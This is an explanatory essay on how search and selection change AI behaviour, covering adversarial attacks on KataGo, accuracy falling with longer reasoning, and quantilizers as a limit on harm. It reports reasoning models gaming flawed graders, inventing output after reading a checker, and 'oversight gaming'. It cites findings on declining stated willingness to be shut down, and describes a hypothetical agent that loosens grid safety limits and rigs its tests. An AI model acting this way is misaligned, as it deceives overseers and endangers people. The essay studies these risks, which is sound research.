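Suppose each player always has two moves, 62 percent of positions at every depth are wins for the player to move, and the results of neighboring positions are unrelated. If the evaluator misjudges 10 percent of positions, a search two moves deep misjudges the current position 14 percent of the time, and a search six moves deep misjudges it 25 percent of the time. The error rate rises with depth because a misjudged position can change which move looks best at each level.

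Nau also found games without this effect, in which neighboring positions tend to have similar results, as they usually do in Go and chess. If both of a player's moves lead to a win, the search misses the win only if the evaluator misjudges both.

Real programs can still get worse with more search. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on endgame puzzles that a separate program could solve exactly. On the 22 original puzzles, KataGo's strong network found a correct move 58 percent of the time without search and 74 percent with 100 visits (simulations). As they raised the limit to 102,400 visits, its success rate rose further and then declined. The weak network kept improving over the same range but reached only about 60 percent.

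In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one in a longer search. Its estimated chance of winning stayed high for both winning and losing moves, so extra visits couldn't separate them. These puzzles are unusually hard because White wins by only half a point with perfect play. Also, 22 puzzles are too few to show exactly where the decline begins.

Haque found similar cases in chess. In one endgame, Leela's policy gave a winning move a prior of 36 percent, but every search up to 1,600 simulations chose a drawing move because the value estimates were wrong throughout the winning line. In another, the policy and all the standard searches chose a drawing move, and Leela switched to a winning move only after about 12,000 simulations.

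Such errors can persist even in a program that plays perfectly against normal opponents. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) trained AlphaZero on a game small enough that the true value of every legal position can be calculated. The program played optimally, yet many of its value estimates were badly wrong. In some positions, the policy picked a winning move while the value output predicted a loss. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) measures this disagreement as the KL divergence between the policy and a second policy based on the value estimates. It also shows that the network no longer plays optimally without search.

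### Players trained to beat KataGo

An opponent can exploit these errors by steering the game towards positions that the network misjudges. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to do this to KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022), with about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The program could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

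The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attacker itself plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often corrected this estimate only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned this strategy from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

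KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further and beat the new version too. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses: more training on these positions, nine rounds of alternately training the attacker and the defender, and a vision transformer, which is a different type of neural network. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each version.

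| Version under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | No search | 100% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
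| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search made the original KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost most games at 10 million visits per move. That much search takes over an hour a move on expensive home equipment. The results at 1 million and 10 million visits come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

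Search protected better against some other attacks. After the nine rounds of training, a new attacker won 81 percent of games when the defender used 512 visits per move, but only 4 percent at 4,096. The defenses worked against the attacks the program had trained on but failed against newly trained attackers, which often took much less computing power to train than the defense had used. Tseng and colleagues tested versions up to May 2024, so later ones may be more robust.

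These attacks show how the explanations for search's success can fail together. If the network misjudges every position in a line of play in the same way, averaging doesn't cancel the error, and the opponent's replies don't expose it until the search reaches the capture. Self-play doesn't correct the error either if neither side ever tries the attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training against an identical opponent is the main cause, since the attack also works against a different type of network.

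### Whether these programs optimize their reward

Users of AI safety forums disagree about whether a program like AlphaZero really optimizes its reward, which is the result of the game. Those who think it does argue that with enough search the tree would cover the entire game, so true results would replace the network's estimates and the program would play perfectly. In their view, the network just stores the results of earlier searches. They also point out that Go programs often give up territory when they are ahead to make the win more certain, as one would expect if only winning counts.

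Others reply that the search mostly relies on the network's estimates, which might reflect something that only correlated with winning during training, such as capturing pieces. One of them would accept that the program mainly optimizes reward if most of its strength came from searching over real game results.

The argument from unlimited search is correct, but no computer can come close to searching the whole game. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and KataGo still lost games to an adversarial program when it searched 10 million visits per move. In practice, these programs maximize an estimate of winning, and training on real game results keeps that estimate close to the truth.

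### What carries over to language models

A language model with a reward model usually shares only one of these advantages in full, the prior. The candidates come from the base policy, so outputs that it almost never writes are unlikely to appear. Selection at every step weakens this protection because it can build a very rare text from ordinary sentences.

Adding a sentence to an email changes the text in a perfectly predictable way. But the reward model's score for the finished email is still an estimate, and no true result replaces it. Proof checkers, and to a lesser extent software tests, do provide something like the result of a game, which may be one reason heavy search has worked so well in mathematics.

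Ordinary best-of-n scores each draft once and picks the highest, so it has no averaging to reduce the error in the winning score. A developer could average the scores of several reward models, but these models tend to make the same mistakes. Best-of-n also has no equivalent of the opponent. A second model could look for flaws in the highest-scoring draft, but it would help only with flaws it can recognize.

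Correcting the scorer can be expensive. AlphaGo Zero could generate millions of games and get the true result of each for almost nothing, whereas a developer usually has to pay people to judge the outputs that selection favors. The email shop can correct its scorer more cheaply by retraining it on actual sales. Drafts that the scorer overrated would sell poorly, and the retrained scorer would rate similar drafts lower. But an email that misleads a customer into buying would still count as a success, so retraining could make the scorer favor misleading emails even more.

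## Longer reasoning as a form of search

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, largely on problems with checkable answers, and many developers let users choose how much effort the model spends. As it reasons, the model may compare options and keep the best, though no outside program ranks them. If it does, even a single sample involves selection, which casts doubt on the argument's first premise, that a policy sampled once behaves moderately.

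### Three accounts of a long chain of thought

One account of longer reasoning is that the model searches internally. Before writing an email, the assistant might think of 20 selling points, judge which would sell best and use that one. This is best-of-20 within a single answer, with the model's own judgment as the scorer. If the model overrates exaggerated claims, it would use them more often, just as the invented discounts became more common when software chose among 64 drafts.

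Another explanation is that the model carries out learned procedures that need many steps, like long multiplication. More reasoning would then help until the procedure is complete and make little difference after that.

It is also possible that extra reasoning mostly gives the model more chances to go wrong. At each step, it could misread the question, make a mistake or abandon a correct answer.

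| Account | Accuracy as reasoning grows | Errors on repeated attempts | Exploitation of a flawed scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search | Rises if the model's judgment is sound, may fall if it isn't | Increasingly alike | Increases |
| Learned procedure | Rises, then levels off | Fewer, with no particular pattern | Little change |
| Drift | Falls after some point | Increasingly varied | Little change |

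The accounts can overlap, since a model may learn a procedure of listing options and comparing them. It may also do different things on different tasks.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning does worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. They tested nine models, all now superseded: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

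The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they gave most models a token budget and told them to use all of it, and they used the low, medium and high settings on OpenAI's models. In the natural setup, they didn't mention length. They drew five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and compared the accuracy of the shortest with that of the longer ones.

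The first of four task families consisted of trivial counting questions with distractions. In an example from Gema and colleagues, someone has an apple and an orange, a friend says there is a 61 percent probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange, and the model must say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning grew longer, and to about 80 percent when the distractions were pieces of Python code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 percent in the natural setup when a question contained five distractions.

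OpenAI's models mostly answered correctly despite the numerical distractions, but made errors when a question was worded like a well-known problem. One question resembled the birthday paradox, a puzzle about how likely two people in a room are to share a birthday, but asked only how many rooms there were. The models tried to apply the paradox's solution. The accuracy of o3 rose when the researchers added more distractions, apparently because these made the resemblance to the paradox less obvious.

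In the second family, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning. The problem went away for almost all the models when they were shown 8 or 16 example students and those students' grades.

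The third family was logic puzzles in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who has which job or lives in which position. In the natural setup, all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers. In those answers, the models often tested one hypothesis after another and expressed doubt about sound deductions.

The last family covered behavior relevant to AI risk, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness to be switched off fell from 60 to 47 percent. The share rose from 72 to 76 percent for o3 and stayed at about 71 to 72 percent for DeepSeek R1. Gema and colleagues focused on this set of questions because it showed clear trends, while most results on the other 14 sets were flat or noisy. Sonnet 4 often questioned whether the preference it described was real, and stating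 a preference is not the same as trying to avoid shutdown.

Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. The study therefore shows that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

### Whether length causes the errors

The natural setup compares answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't explain the result. But it can't rule out that the model got confused early in an attempt, and that this confusion caused both the longer reasoning and the wrong answer.

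The controlled setup deals with this objection better. The researchers set the budget in advance and averaged all the answers given under it, so a model's confusion on one attempt couldn't change which group that attempt was counted in. But this setup tests the effect of the instruction as well as the effect of length. A model told to spend thousands of tokens counting two fruits may respond as if the question were a trick. Even when the researchers told Claude models that they needn't use the whole budget, the models still did worse on the numerical distractions, which makes this explanation less likely.

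The two setups gave different results in important cases. DeepSeek R1's fall from 70 to 30 percent appeared only in the natural setup. On the logic puzzles, the three Claude models and o3-mini generally became more accurate with larger assigned budgets, although their naturally longer answers were less accurate. Confusion could therefore explain some of the most striking results, but it does not explain well why Claude Opus 4's errors on the counting questions also increased with the assigned budget.

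### Right answers found and then abandoned

Researchers first used the term overthinking mainly for wasted computation, as in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024). In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) asked whether overthinking also reduces accuracy. They tested two open models with 32 billion parameters on 60 problems from the AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. If a model tried to stop early, their program added the word "Wait" to make it continue, and it ended the reasoning when the budget ran out.

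The better model, a version of DeepSeek R1, solved 28.2 percent of the problems with 500 tokens, 53.8 percent with 8,000 and 55.8 percent with 12,000. Its accuracy fell slightly, to 54.9 percent, with 16,000 tokens. On a set of 198 science questions, its accuracy peaked at 55.6 percent with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1 percent with 16,000, a difference of about five questions. Easy mathematics problems needed only 1,000 to 1,500 tokens, while the hardest benefited from up to about 8,000.

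Zhou and colleagues also counted changes of answer and concluded that reasoning beyond about 7,000 tokens did more harm than good on the AIME problems. But their counts don't fit their accuracy figures. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, they report 43 changes from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, which should have lowered accuracy, yet they also report that accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points. The accuracy figures alone mostly show gains leveling off, since the fall after 12,000 tokens is about half a problem.

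The researchers read 80 cases in which a model lost a correct answer. In 54 of them, the model had explicitly reconsidered that answer and rejected it. In one, the model had correctly counted 220 arrangements, then decided it had overcounted and changed its answer to 198.

Simple arithmetic shows how such reversals could lower accuracy on easy problems first. Suppose that in each round of reconsideration, a model corrects a wrong answer 10 percent of the time and abandons a right one 2 percent of the time. Its accuracy then moves towards 10/(10 + 2), or about 83 percent, wherever it starts. After ten rounds, accuracy rises from 30 percent to about 68 percent on a hard problem, and falls from 95 percent to about 87 percent on an easy one. The model doesn't need to be maximizing anything for this to happen.

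### Consistent or scattered errors

Repeated attempts at the same question can help to tell drift from internal search. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, typically collected at least 30 attempts per question. They divided the error into bias, which is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around that average. They then calculated

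error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Error-incoherence is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose error comes entirely from variation among its answers.

Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was much more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same.

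Assigning a larger budget had a different effect, as it did on the logic puzzles. It slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, possibly because the models had more room to correct mistakes. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* objects that a long argument can make more of the answer choices look plausible, whichever model writes it. The split by length therefore doesn't establish that long reasoning makes a model less coherent.

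Claude Sonnet 4's answers about being switched off became more inconsistent with longer reasoning. On one question, which the researchers picked as an extreme case, it switched sides on almost every attempt. The fall from 60 to 47 percent could therefore partly reflect growing inconsistency in choosing between two options, rather than a stronger preference for continuing to run.

In a toy experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Each network then continued from its own earlier steps. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

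In the forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that error-incoherence is only a proportion, so a model that makes almost no errors could score close to 1, and that score would be no evidence that it can't pursue a harmful goal. In reply, the research team accepted some of the criticisms and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the quality they had studied.

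Another limitation of the study matters more for the argument about selection. Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their tasks were well specified, and they expect that consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve if an objective is badly specified. Scattered errors on science questions are therefore weak evidence about how a model reasons when a wrong answer would earn a high score.

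### Where more effort helps

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning usually made two early OpenAI reasoning models harder to mislead. If long reasoning were mostly drift, it should have made them easier to mislead. In one test, an attacker could insert text into an arithmetic problem to make the model answer 42, and the model had instructions to ignore that text. As the model reasoned for longer, the attacks often stopped working almost entirely. Longer reasoning gave no such protection when the rule was ambiguous, because attackers could phrase a harmful request so that answering it did not clearly break the rule.

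*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found similar benefits in open models. Larger reasoning budgets generally made them better at ignoring planted instructions and keeping their own instructions secret, but didn't clearly change how they handled harmful requests. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), reasoning made models more honest, but budget size hardly mattered for Gemini 3 Flash. The models also settled on an answer long before they stopped reasoning, and then much of the later text can't be a search that determines the answer.

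Current models can gain a lot from extra effort. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 43 on a broad index of ability at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at high and 57 at maximum. The improvement is largest at the start, as the learned-procedure account predicts, though a search with a good scorer could produce the same pattern.

*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026) compared models at different effort settings on 20 requests for new features in a web application built with the Ruby on Rails framework. Each model made three attempts at each request. OpenAI's models used roughly three to eight times as many reasoning tokens per step at the higher setting, but the difference was much smaller for other companies' models.

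| Model | Solved at default effort | Solved at higher effort | Extra reasoning per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35% | 53% | 3 to 8 times as much |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 28% | 3 to 8 times as much |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25% | 32% | About 60% more |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32% | 32% | Not reported |
| Grok 4.6 | 15% | 17% | 25% more |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 23% | 3% more |

Gemini's decline is poor evidence of overthinking. The model succeeded in 14 of 60 attempts instead of 17, with hardly any extra reasoning, so chance could easily explain the difference. Claude Fable's result is more interesting because its cost doubled and it still failed the same requests on the same checks. Another model got a high score by breaking the test's rules, and the testers replaced that score with a lower one from a stricter rerun.

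Some of the improvement came from checking work against real results, rather than from private thought alone. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, went from solving none of the tasks to solving 27 percent. At the higher setting, it took 90 steps instead of 19 and ran the software's tests five times as often. It could use the test results to correct its judgments, as a Go program does with final outcomes when it searches to the end of a game.

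### When the model reasons about the scorer

The internal-search account's most distinctive prediction concerns tasks where a bad action scores well. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight such settings for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, one task had no description, and a program checked only that the agent's submission for it was in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then invented a summary of an article that didn't exist.

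All six models tested at different effort levels exploited such flaws more often at high effort than at low effort, but the effect was weak, and for three of them the margins of error overlapped. Every model also had at least one setting in which more effort reduced exploitation. In the sales setting, for example, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. Overall, the two Claude models exploited flaws at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it, so some exploitation doesn't seem to depend on reasoning.

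Training had a clearer effect. The researchers compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was the first with further reinforcement learning for reasoning, and it exploited flaws 32 to 170 percent more often. Part of this increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the original models made too little progress on the complicated tasks to have a chance to cheat.

Some chains of thought do look like deliberate search against a scorer. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes models that acknowledge the rules of a game, consider legitimate moves, dismiss them and then cheat. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" for acting on such reasoning in a way that undermines an evaluation. These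 cases most resemble the email assistant that compares selling points, except that the model is trying to predict an outside scorer's judgment.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) took three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained versions of each on data in which 0, 5, 10, 50, 90 or 100 percent of the examples showed reward hacking, meaning that the answer exploited a weakness in the grading. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the internal activations of the 100 percent version from those of the 0 percent version, and used it to monitor the others.

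Asking the Llama and Falcon models to reason before answering strengthened the hacking signal in the versions with 5 or 10 percent hacking examples. The effect was weaker or reversed in Qwen. At 50 and 90 percent, the signal was already high, so it had little room to grow. In the benign versions, it stayed low however long the model reasoned.

The study suggests that reasoning can amplify a tendency that training has already produced, but doesn't create one. The evidence is limited, because the classifier measures how closely a model's internal activity resembles that of the hack-trained model, and this resemblance can increase without any change in behavior. The benign version was also the classifier's example of harmless activity, so its low signal is not very surprising. The longest chains of thought had only 512 tokens, far fewer than current models often use.

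### Whether inverse scaling supports the argument

Gao and colleagues could identify overoptimization because they measured both the score and the true value of each answer, whereas Gema and colleagues measured only the decline in accuracy. When a model miscounts two fruits after thousands of tokens, no plausible grader would prefer its answer. Nobody has measured an internal sense of thoroughness that the model might be maximizing, and without a measurement, that explanation could fit almost any error.

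Worse performance with longer reasoning is therefore not evidence of stronger maximization. If the errors also become more scattered, that is some evidence against the idea that longer reasoning turns a model into a maximizer, because a maximizer with more time should more reliably settle on whatever its scorer rates highest. But inverse scaling does make good behavior in tests with short reasoning less reassuring, since it shows that a model may behave differently when it reasons for longer.

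The studies of flawed scorers give the argument more support, because extra reasoning sometimes led models to take actions that scored well but that nobody wanted. So far, reasoning effort has had a smaller and less consistent effect in these studies than training has. A developer who wants to know whether longer reasoning will make a model exploit its scorer should first check whether training has already taught the model to do so.

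## What a moderate policy still protects once selection is added

Selection can make a fault more common only by a limited factor, so a policy that rarely misbehaves on its own still provides some protection. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a type of agent based on such a limit, which she called a quantilizer.

### The quantilizer and its guarantee

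A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions that its designer trusts, such as a model of what people would do. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, the agent gets closer to maximizing the score over everything the base distribution could produce.

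Write D(a) for the base probability of action a, and h(a) for the harm it does, which is zero or more. The quantilizer's probability Q(a) is zero outside the top fraction and at most D(a)/q inside it. Therefore

expected harm = Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·h(a).

The last sum is the base distribution's expected harm, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does at most 100 times as much harm on average as the base distribution. The proof uses no facts about the scorer, so the guarantee holds however bad the scorer is.

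Best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q, because it makes no output more than n times as likely. Suppose one in 10,000 of the email assistant's drafts contains an invented discount that costs the shop $500. The expected cost per email is 5 cents without selection and at most $3.20 with the best of 64 drafts.

A quantilizer gets a better average score than best-of-n for the same guarantee. If scores follow a bell curve, picking at random from the top 1/64 of drafts gives an average score 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.34 for best-of-64. A quantilizer could match best-of-64's average by picking from the top 2.5 percent, which would limit the increase in harm to a factor of 40 instead of 64.

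### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are the best possible rule if the designer knows nothing about which actions are harmful. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates the argument. Suppose a rule makes one output t times as likely as before. If all the harm comes from that output, the rule multiplies expected harm by t. Therefore, no rule can guarantee a tighter bound on the increase in expected harm than its largest density ratio.

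Suppose the designer accepts a limit of t and wants the highest average score within it. Moving probability from a lower-scoring output to a higher-scoring one raises the average, and this can continue until the top outputs are all t times as likely as before and the others have a probability of zero. The result is a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

The guarantee covers only harms. If the scorer also leaves out benefits, the base policy may look safe because its good outputs offset its bad ones. For example, if the assistant mentions a product's allergy risk in one draft in ten, selecting drafts with a sales scorer could eliminate those warnings. A limit on how much more common outputs become wouldn't prevent this. Carey shows that if the omitted benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee.

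Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a car had to leave a valley but was scored on how far to the right it was. In another, a robot had to hop forward but was scored on leaning forward. In the third, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. On all three tasks, agents trained to maximize the flawed score exploited it, and the quantilizers did better by the true measure.

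Plain imitation of the human players was harder to beat. A quantilizer that imitated the top 1 percent of runs did much better than imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The top 1 percent of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games, so a lack of data may partly explain the result there.

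### When the base policy is not safe

Even if selection multiplies a model's rate of harm by only a small factor, the result is high when the original rate was high. On the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues cite, reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 percent. This lowered the largest n at which the guarantee rules out constant exploitation from about 166 to 7. A developer who adds selection to a model trained with reinforcement learning multiplies that model's rate of harm, not the rate of the people whose writing it first learned from.

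A policy trained only to imitate trusted people avoids this problem, but *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to such an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the people. Suppose the people would never take a certain action, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in a million. An agent that copies the imitator exactly then has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

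Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the people's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the data, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then pursues the scorer's goal. Both fit the data equally well. The second program is longer because it has to describe the event and the goal, and each extra bit halves its weight.

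If the extra description takes 20 bits, the imitator assigns this sudden change of behavior a probability of roughly one in a million once the event happens, however long the resulting plan is. One round of best-of-64 could raise that to at most 64 in a million. Ten rounds of best-of-4 could multiply the original probability by up to about a million, which would remove the protection. More training data helps, but extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

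Real language models only loosely resemble this ideal imitator. Cohen and colleagues used a KL penalty to train an agent from Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, and the agent exploited the model's tendency to leave some probability on simple behaviors. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, but the exact version needs too much computation to test.

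A language model's rare outputs may also imitate a quite different author than its typical outputs do. Suppose someone asks a model to write as a brilliant and well-meaning biologist. One AI safety researcher suggests that a single sample would probably imitate a biologist who could exist today, while the best of very many samples might imitate one more capable than any living person, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. A developer would learn little about these rare outputs from reading ordinary samples. Another researcher replied that the statistical effect of filtering probably matters less than training data that was already unsafe.

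### Linked decisions and difficult feats

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. But the guarantee carries over if each decision causes a separate harm, as with invented discounts sent to different customers. The total harm is then the sum of the harms from each email, so selecting the best of 64 drafts every time multiplies the expected total by at most 64.

The guarantee weakens if harm depends on a combination of decisions. Suppose a customer is harmed only after receiving ten high-pressure emails in a row. Each draft the assistant writes has a 5 percent chance of being high-pressure, regardless of the earlier emails, and high-pressure drafts always outscore the others. Without selection, the chance of ten in a row is about one in 10 trillion. With best-of-64 for each email, it is 68 percent, because selection raises the chance for every email and these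 increases multiply.

The shop could instead generate 64 complete series of ten emails and pick one. The chance of ten high-pressure emails would then be at most 64 in 10 trillion. This guarantee is stronger, but the shop would have far less ability to improve each email.

The same trade-off limits what a quantilizer can safely achieve. Suppose a fraction p of the base policy's outputs succeed at a difficult task. A rule that succeeds every time must make those outputs 1/p times as likely on average, so the guaranteed upper bound on its rate of harm can't be lower than 1/p times the base policy's rate. The guarantee is useful only if serious harm is much rarer than success under the base policy.

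If the assistant wins back an angry customer with one draft in 1,000 and tells a damaging lie in one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 tells such a lie in at most one email in 1,000. The guarantee is much less useful for a task the base policy accomplishes once in a billion attempts, such as designing a cure for a disease. Catastrophic outputs would then have to be far rarer than one in a billion, which no realistic test could confirm.

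### Four meanings of a moderate policy

A policy may seem moderate because its outputs are usually modest, because they vary little, because it stops once it finds something good enough, or because it won't do certain things. Selection affects each of these properties differently.

Having modest typical outputs offers little protection alone. Suppose two email assistants write drafts that put the same average pressure on customers, 50 on a scale where anything above 80 is unacceptable. The pressure in each assistant's drafts follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5 for the narrow assistant and 15 for the wide one. The sales scorer always gives the pushier draft a higher score.

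| | Narrow assistant | Wide assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average pressure, one draft | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that one draft is above 80 | 1 in 1 billion | 2.3% |
| Average pressure, best of 64 | 62 | 85 |
| Chance that the best of 64 is above 80 | 1 in 16 million | 77% |

A few unselected drafts from each assistant would look much the same, but selection makes the difference obvious. Thin tails, meaning that extreme outputs are very rare, therefore protect much better than a modest average does. They also limit the benefits of selection, because an assistant whose drafts are all alike gives a good scorer little to choose from. The narrow assistant's safety also depends on the bell curve holding for one-in-a-billion outputs, which are far too rare for a developer to measure directly.

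A policy's stopping rule does not limit what the surrounding software does with its outputs. The assistant might stop revising each draft once it seems good enough, but a program can collect 64 such drafts and send the most extreme one. The rule protects against extreme outputs only to the extent that it keeps the drafts from being extreme.

Even an agent that makes all its own decisions might not remain a satisficer. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a target. If the agent can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer is often an easy way to reach the target, since a maximizer achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer.

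A reader supplied an example in which the agent has to rewrite itself to meet its target. Sally wants at least nine paperclips on average and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can decline to get ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine and average 8.5. As a maximizer, she would hold out for ten and average nine. She therefore meets her target only if she becomes a maximizer before the toss.

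The argument shows that becoming a maximizer can be an acceptable plan, but not that the agent will choose it. Other readers pointed out that a satisficer's behavior is undefined when several plans are good enough. Sally could also commit to a whole strategy in advance and decline the nine paperclips without rewriting herself. And if she placed no value on paperclips beyond the ninth, she would gain nothing by changing. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer of a bounded quantity.

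Quantilizers partly address this problem. MIRI argues that handing control to a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If one in a million plans from the base distribution hands control to a maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking such a plan in each decision. The protection is weaker if the base policy often proposes starting other AI agents, as a coding assistant might.

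An assistant that very reliably avoids an action will still rarely take it once selection is added. If the assistant writes a threatening email once in 100 attempts and the scorer rates threats above refusals, best-of-64 returns a threat nearly half the time. If it writes one only once in a trillion attempts, threats stay extremely rare. An action with a probability of exactly zero, such as using a tool the assistant has no access to, stays impossible however many samples the program draws.

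Refusals that depend on recognizing a harmful request may be less reliable when a search divides the work into harmless-looking steps. But selection can strengthen refusals if the scorer prefers them, as in Lin and Zhang's experiment, where selection made an attack on the model less successful.

### Catastrophe from full optimization

Quantilizers limit harm relative to a base policy, but that limit doesn't show whether full optimization would be disastrous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which it would be. In the paper's model, an agent knows its environment and maximizes a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. The designer chose that objective in advance to approximate what people want.

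They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between two values, the contemporary value and the primordial value. The contemporary value is what an agent achieves when it acts without any information about its environment or human preferences, like a robot with an untrained neural network that falls over and lies there. The primordial value is what a highly capable agent achieves when it maximizes an objective unrelated to human preferences. It is usually much worse, because the agent may rearrange the world in pursuit of something arbitrary.

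One of their examples is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. An agent that acts at random would probably do little damage, since it couldn't get its changes accepted. A very capable agent could reduce outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, then change the simulator so that the tests still passed. This could cause a huge blackout.

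Their main theorem gives the minimum information about human preferences that the objective must contain to avoid catastrophe, on a scale where outcomes are worth between −1 and 1:

information ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ/2).

Here V† is the safety threshold, and V̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the results from maximizing an unrelated objective. The KL term treats the two numbers as probabilities of heads for two coins. Each possible outcome has some probability that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest of these probabilities.

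The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. If each outcome is possible in only one environment in a million, the objective has to rank about a million safe outcomes correctly to be sure that one of them is available. With V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ/2 = 0.01, the KL term is about 2.3 bits, so the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two outputs provides at most one bit, so a designer relying on such choices would need at least 2.3 million.

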